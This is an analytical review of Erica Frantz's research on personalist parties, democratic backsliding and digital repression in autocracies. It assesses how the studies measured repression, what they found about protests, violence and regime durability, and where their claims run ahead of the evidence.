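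Voters matter in this argument because they take cues from politicians they trust. In Frantz's view, British Conservatives showed their supporters that Boris Johnson's conduct was unacceptable by forcing him out. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, by contrast, Republican leaders one by one accepted the story of a stolen election, and many of their voters followed.

It is debatable how much of the world's democratic decline party personalism explains. CNAS's 2024 announcement of the launch of *The Origins of Elected Strongmen* calls personalism "the key culprit for democracy's ills", and CEIBS's abstract of the project likewise makes personalist parties the key agent of backsliding. Frantz was more careful in 2026, when she called party personalism a good early warning sign but doubted that any single factor drives backsliding everywhere. She also suspects, though she called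 it a hunch, that social media have helped such parties spread because candidates can now reach voters without local branches.

Kempf found her case strong but noted that most scholars still prefer to study populism, and he raised several examples that seemed not to fit her argument. One was Emmanuel Macron, who founded a party that originally shared his initials, yet French democracy has changed little. Frantz agreed that the party is personalist but suggested that Macron differs because he appointed experienced, qualified people who do not depend on his favour. That is plausible, but she offered the explanation after the fact, and it relies on something outside the party measure. It would be stronger if competent appointments also predicted which other personalist parties turn out to be harmless.

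Bukele is a problem for the part of the theory about voters. Kempf pointed out that he sent soldiers into the legislature, which is hard to mistake for normal politics. Frantz explains his popularity by saying that people can walk outside at night after years of terrifying crime, and for now overlook the mass imprisonment that came with this safety. Those voters may understand the bargain and accept it. El Salvador's two traditional parties had also lost the public's trust before Bukele arrived. A collapse of that kind can make both a personalist party and an attack on democratic institutions more likely, and scoring parties early does not rule out this common cause.

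### Commentary on the United States

Frantz and her co-authors have applied the theory to Donald Trump. In a *Politico* article that Political Wire quotes, published when the book came out, they wrote that powerful figures in the ruling party are the best protection against an elected leader who undermines democracy. They counted the Republican Party among the parties whose leader has disproportionate influence.

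Their article in *The Conversation* followed on 19 February 2025, a month into Trump's second term, as the administration was dismissing large numbers of federal employees and dismantling the US Agency for International Development. The three authors drew on other countries to argue that such cuts build a leader's personal power. This argument is linked to the earlier research by control over appointments, one of the eight indicators for dictators. But elected governments also cut staff for ordinary reasons of policy or cost. By the standard Frantz applied to Macron, much depends on whether competent people or loyalists fill the remaining posts.

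A year later, she spoke to Kempf about developments outside the party. She said that events around ICE (the federal immigration enforcement agency) and Trump's efforts to purge the military resembled to some degree what one would expect in an autocracy. Her measure for democracies would not capture either of these. She also described talk of a third term as a way to test public opinion, and warned that repeating the idea makes it seem normal.

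The Republican Party is a harder case for her theory than Nuevas Ideas. It existed for more than 150 years before Trump led it, so it lacks the clearest sign of a personalist party. Many of its senior politicians also opposed him in 2016. A score fixed before a leader takes office works well for a party built around one person, but it can miss a takeover that happens while the leader is in office. The American case therefore depends more on how Republican politicians have behaved since 2016 than on how the party began.

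Frantz assumes that most leaders want more power, often because they sincerely believe the country would benefit, and that the strength of their parties decides how far they get. She therefore does not think the outcome depends on Trump's personality. She advises opponents to act early, while elections are still reasonably fair, and to build broad coalitions. She argues against copying a strongman's methods, because polarisation would then outlast his defeat. Her examples of leaders whom voters removed in time include Jair Bolsonaro in Brazil and Janez Janša in Slovenia.

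## The turn to digital repression and what the study found

In early 2020 Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright turned to digital forms of low-intensity repression. They published an article for general readers, *The Digital Dictators* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2020), and a working paper with the full statistics from the same analysis, *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (2020). The working paper defines digital repression as the use of new technologies, mainly the internet, social media and AI, to repress citizens and keep political control.

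### From coups to protests

The order of Frantz's publications suggests how she came to study digital repression, though this is an inference and not her own account. In "A Dictator's Toolkit" (2014), she and Kendall-Taylor asked how one method of control changes a ruler's use of another. Six years later they asked the same question about digital tools and violence. In "Mimicking Democracy to Prolong Autocracies", also from 2014, they argued that dictators had learned to use elections and other democratic institutions to stay in power. In 2020 they described the same pattern with digital technology. Social media helped bring down long-ruling dictators in Egypt, Libya, Tunisia and Yemen, and other autocrats then learned to use it for their own purposes.

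Frantz and her co-authors began studying digital repression because of their interest in popular revolt, which also dates from 2014. In the Autocratic Regimes data set, coups ended about a third of the 198 autocracies that fell between 1946 and 2000, and protests ended 16 percent. From 2001 to 2017, coups accounted for about 9 percent of the collapses and protests for 23 percent. They concluded that protest had become the main threat to dictators.

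The later shares represent only about four coups and ten protests. Protests overtook coups mainly because coups became rare; in both periods, protests ended slightly more than one regime every two years. The data end before the run of coups in West Africa that began in Mali in 2020, although several of those removed elected governments and would not count here. The two texts also differ on elections. In the working paper, elections tie with protests as the most common ending, while the article counts 19 regimes that lost power through elections. The authors point out that many of those elections followed mass protests.

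Frantz's CV lists a Luminate Foundation grant to the three authors for "Technology and the Personalization of Politics" from 2020 to 2022. The total budget was $314,649, and the CV lists $34,000 of it as external funding. In 2021 Luminate published their working paper on a new index of personalism in democracies, so the grant probably supported the research on parties too.

Also in 2021, Frantz and Kendall-Taylor reviewed the research on "digitized autocracy" for the US Agency for International Development (USAID), and Frantz gave a talk on the subject there that September. They later summarised the field in a chapter of *Digital Repression*, edited by Ogden and Hagen (2023), an e-book from the journal *Global Policy*.

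### How AI could help a dictator

Frantz and her coauthors start with the number of people a traditional secret police force needs. By some accounts, East Germany's Stasi had one spy for every 66 citizens, but few dictatorships can recruit and train so many people and keep them loyal. Iraq under Saddam Hussein had only one spy for every 5,090 citizens. Software can read messages and track movements with a much smaller staff. Citizens who assume that the state is watching may also start to censor themselves.

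A government can also buy these tools abroad and train a small group of officials to use them. By 2020 the Chinese company Huawei had supplied surveillance technology to more than a dozen authoritarian regimes. Israeli companies had sold spyware to several others, including Angola, Bahrain and Kazakhstan.

The second advantage is finer targeting. Facial recognition, automated text analysis and large collections of personal records help the police identify likely dissidents, sometimes before they act. Arresting a few chosen people should provoke less anger than arresting a crowd. But a government with better information may still choose mass repression. In Xinjiang, one of the authors' examples, China combined facial recognition at neighbourhood gates with the detention of more than a million Uyghurs.

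AI also speeds up censorship, because it can sort through far more text and images than human censors can. It helps rulers watch their own officials too. The Chinese authorities often allow complaints about local corruption to stay on Weibo, a social media platform, because the posts show them which officials are performing badly. With linked databases, a government can also co-opt people by granting or refusing services, such as travel documents, according to their behaviour.

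Most of the evidence for these mechanisms comes from individual cases, many of them in China, whose capacity Frantz and her coauthors call unique. They were forecasting when they wrote about deepfakes and personally tailored propaganda, more than two years before the release of ChatGPT. The 2023 chapter discusses AI mainly as a means of surveillance. It cites a finding that 80 percent of the fifty countries with the highest military spending use AI-based surveillance, but cautions that they do not necessarily use it for repression.

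### How the study measures digital repression

The data come from the Digital Society Project, part of Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research programme that asks country experts to rate political systems. The repression index combines six ratings for each country and year:

- how far the government censors political posts on social media;
- how closely it monitors political content there;
- how often it shuts down social media;
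- how often it shuts down the internet;
- how often it blocks websites for political reasons;
- how widely people use social media platforms that the government controls.

A separate index measures digital capacity, meaning what a state is technically able to do online, whether or not it does it. It covers cyber security, the ability to shut down the internet and block websites, and the staff and resources to regulate online content. Dictatorships average 0.79 on repression, compared with -0.51 for democracies. The gap in capacity is smaller, at 0.39 compared with -0.11. Eritrea and Tajikistan repress more than one would expect from their capacity, because simple methods such as internet shutdowns take little skill.

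None of the six questions mentions AI. A high rating for monitoring might reflect either AI or a large staff of human censors. The statistics therefore test digital repression in general, up to 2017, not the advantages the authors attribute to AI.

The six ratings agree closely with one another but poorly with outside records. The index correlates at only 0.17 to 0.25 with two counts of internet shutdowns and a score for political filtering. Frantz and colleagues suggest that the counts include many local shutdowns, such as those in Kashmir, while the experts rate the country as a whole. That may explain the mismatch with the counts, but not the one with the filtering score. The outside records are not clearly better, though, because the two shutdown counts correlate with each other at only 0.24.

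The study compares each year's protests and regime collapses with the previous year's repression score, because an uprising can itself change the score for that year. In Tunisia, for example, protesters overthrew President Zine El Abidine Ben Ali in January 2011, online controls then loosened, and the experts gave the country a much lower score for 2011. Without the lag, low repression would seem to have come before the uprising. The experts still rated past years in hindsight. The first version of the survey appeared in 2019 and covered years back to 2000, so they often knew which regimes had survived.

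### Fewer protests

The protest data cover anti-government demonstrations of at least 50 people. The main estimates are based on changes within the same regime and adjust for factors including digital capacity, population, online media use and the time since the last protest. A one-unit rise in the repression index, slightly more than one standard deviation, lowers the chance of a protest in the following year from a baseline of 58 percent to between 52 and 54 percent. The same rise reduces the study's measure of the number of protests by roughly 6 to 10 percent.

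Both texts also report that 60 percent of dictatorships faced at least one protest between 2000 and 2017. The appendix to the working paper gives 94 percent for almost the same period. The lower figure is probably the share of years with a protest, which matches the 58 percent baseline.

The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Every model of protest in the appendix gives a negative estimate, but the estimated fall is 13 points in one linear model and 35 in another, which tracks changes within regimes. Some of the within-regime estimates narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance. Another problem is that the protest data come from news reports. A government that censors the internet may keep some protests out of the news, and the data would then show a fall even if just as many people had demonstrated.

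Frantz and her co-authors use Cambodia as their main example. After a fraudulent election in July 2013, thousands demanded a new vote. One internet provider temporarily blocked Facebook, and officials in one province closed more than 40 internet cafés. The government later created a "Cyber War Team" to watch for criticism online and gave itself broad powers over telecommunications companies. Protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017.

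The timing only partly fits the argument. According to the authors, the movement had begun to fade by July 2014, before the Cyber War Team or the telecommunications law existed. The opposition also agreed to end its boycott of parliament that month. The police had also used force against the protesters, so one cannot tell from this case how much the digital measures contributed.

### More violence

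Digital repression could either reduce or increase state violence. If it stops protests early, a ruler has less need for torture and killing and can avoid the anger they cause, so digital repression would substitute for violence. If police instead use surveillance to identify whom to arrest, violence becomes more effective, and the two should rise together as complements.

To test this, Frantz and her co-authors compared one-year changes in the digital repression index with one-year changes in a V-Dem index of torture and political killings. The two rose together, which supports the idea that digital repression and violence are complements. An increase in digital repression also predicted an increase in violence the following year. The estimate for the reverse effect was positive but too imprecise to show whether violence also leads to more digital repression.

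Experts supplied both sets of ratings, and they may judge a government more harshly on everything after a bad year. The authors therefore repeated the test with three measures from outside V-Dem, including scores based on reports by Amnesty International and the US State Department. The result held with all three, though its size varied widely. A common cause is harder to rule out, because a government that feels threatened may both tighten control of the internet and torture more prisoners.

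The index of violence also does not distinguish targeted from indiscriminate violence, so the test cannot show that digital tools make repression more precise. The evidence for that claim comes from individual countries. According to press reports, Egypt's government put spyware on dissidents' phones and used the information to arrest at least 33 opposition figures. The political scientist Anita Gohdes found that state violence in Syria was more targeted where the government could monitor the internet.

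### Do digital autocracies last longer?

The evidence that repression also helps regimes last longer, as fewer protests would suggest, is much weaker. In the pooled estimate, which also draws on differences between regimes, a one-unit rise in repression lowers the yearly risk of collapse from 3.7 percent by about 1.3 percentage points, or about a third. But the pooled effect was not significant when the authors used two more common statistical methods. Their appendix is also inconsistent about the main estimate, which is marked as significant in the table but described as not significant in the text.

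The within-regime estimate is close to zero. Regimes that repress more online therefore seem to fall somewhat less often, but a regime that increases its digital repression does not become measurably safer. This may be because secure regimes have the means to build strong digital controls. North Korea and China, both near the top of the index, had already lasted half a century when the internet began to spread. Ben Ali's regime in Tunisia is an exception. It had the third-highest average score, above China's, but fell to protests.

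The models could still have missed a real effect, because they include only 35 collapses and less than a fifth of the variation in digital repression occurs within regimes. The authors argue that the pooled estimate would probably be significant in a sample twice as large if the pattern stayed the same, but finding out whether it would requires that larger sample. They conclude in the appendix that the results "offer little support" for the idea that digital repression stabilises autocracies.

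They were far more confident in *Foreign Affairs*, where they wrote that digital autocracies had "grown far more durable" than both their predecessors and their less technologically skilled peers. As evidence, they reported that 37 of the 91 dictatorships that had lasted more than a year collapsed between 2000 and 2017, and that the survivors had higher average levels of digital repression. This comparison did not include the adjustments made in the working paper.

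The other piece of evidence, which Democracy Digest also quoted, is that the typical dictatorship ruled for about ten years before 2000 and for nearly 25 years since. Digital repression probably doesn't explain most of that change, because its average level in dictatorships rose only slightly after 2000 by the study's own measure.

Three years later, Frantz and Kendall-Taylor made the claim just as strongly in their chapter for Ogden and Hagen, writing that digital repression "is making authoritarian regimes more durable". They cited the working paper, whose results do not establish this. Others have repeated the claim, including 3ie (2023), an organisation that reviews evidence on development programmes. Its brief on USAID's work stated that digitally repressive governments face fewer protests and stay in power longer, citing the same paper without the caveats.

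### Fragile democracies and policy

In the article, the authors also claim that their research links digital tools to a higher risk of democratic backsliding in fragile democracies. The working paper does not support this, because its tests of consequences cover only dictatorships. The authors also cite Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom. Between 2013 and 2018, seven countries fell from "free" to "partly free" in its ratings and three moved the other way. These figures show some democratic decline but not what caused it.

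By 2023 Frantz and Kendall-Taylor had softened the claim. They wrote that less is known about digital repression in democracies, but that it "may be facilitating backsliding" where democracy is already weak. They reason, plausibly, that a government may buy surveillance equipment to fight crime and later use it against its opponents, and that weak courts will not stop it.

The order may often be reversed, with leaders who are already undermining democracy turning to digital tools. AidData's *In backsliding democracies, governments emulate Russian and Chinese digital censorship tactics* describes several such governments, two of which, Uganda and Nicaragua, still lacked the technology to censor consistently. A preprint titled *Digital Authoritarianism*, which uses the same expert survey as Frantz, likewise finds that democracies generally hold back from digital repression, but that under illiberal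 leaders their use of it resembles that of autocracies.

In 2020 Frantz and her co-authors proposed that the US Congress restrict exports of equipment for AI-based identification, such as facial recognition, and consider barring investment in companies that build AI for repression. They said the Treasury should sanction foreign officials who use AI to abuse human rights, starting with those responsible for abuses in Xinjiang. They also called for stronger political and legal frameworks for the use of surveillance technology and for more capable watchdog groups, especially in fragile democracies. They wanted the United States to lead on international rules for AI, beginning with good practice at home.

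Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, who wrote another chapter of the 2023 e-book, doubts that export controls can achieve much, because governments can hardly stop general-purpose technology from spreading once companies sell it. He also argues that experts pay too much attention to the supply of these tools and too little to why a regime wants them. Frantz and Kendall-Taylor partly agree, since their chapter treats the type of regime as one of the best predictors of digital repression. There is little evidence on what works. When 3ie searched six of its evidence maps, it found no evaluations of policies to promote "digital democracy", although it had not looked for that subject specifically when it made the maps.

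### Criticism and newer evidence

*How Authoritarianism Transforms* (Schlumberger, Edel and colleagues, 2023) names both 2020 texts among the important contributions to a field that it says lacks theory. It argues that researchers should start with a dictator's need to know what people are doing, influence their behaviour and shape their beliefs, and then fit each digital tool into that scheme.

The criticism is only partly fair to Frantz and her co-authors, who derived two opposing predictions about violence and tested them. But it does apply to their index, which adds together tools with different purposes. A government that leaves critical posts online so it can monitor the people who wrote them should score high on monitoring and low on censorship, but the combined score doesn't show the difference. Separating the tools would be difficult with these data because the six ratings nearly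 always rise and fall together.

In *Digital authoritarianism*, a review of the field, Roberts and Oosterom complain that many researchers use terms such as "digital repression" without defining them. Frantz and her co-authors do define it, but their definition includes AI, which their index does not measure separately.

The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Strong Yet Brittle* disputes the claim about durability and cites the *Foreign Affairs* article as an example of that view. It argues that authoritarian governments adopt these technologies mainly because they are insecure, and that relying on them will become a weakness. If insecure regimes do repress more online, simple comparisons would understate any protection they gain from it. The near-zero result within regimes could then hide a real benefit, but it is equally consistent with no benefit.

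Daminov (2024), in *When Do Authoritarian Regimes Use Digital Technologies for Covert Repression?*, looked for combinations of conditions that lead to heavy censorship, disinformation and surveillance in 83 non-democratic regimes. A history of violent repression mattered much more than widespread use of the internet and social media, which was not enough by itself. Frantz and her co-authors found that digital repression increased before violence did, while Daminov's results suggest that violent regimes are the ones that take up digital control. Both can be true, because Daminov compares long-standing differences between countries and the working paper follows changes from year to year.

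Researchers can now extend the study with Feldstein's (2026) *Digital Repression Index (updated 2024 data)*, which covers 2004 to 2024, seven years beyond the working paper's sample. The new index keeps five of the study's six ratings, drops the one for government-controlled platforms, and adds measures of arrests for online posts and of false information spread by governments and parties. It comes from the same expert survey, so it shares any bias in the experts' judgments. A new test of regime survival would also need the dates of regime collapses after 2017, when the authors' update of the Autocratic Regimes data ends.
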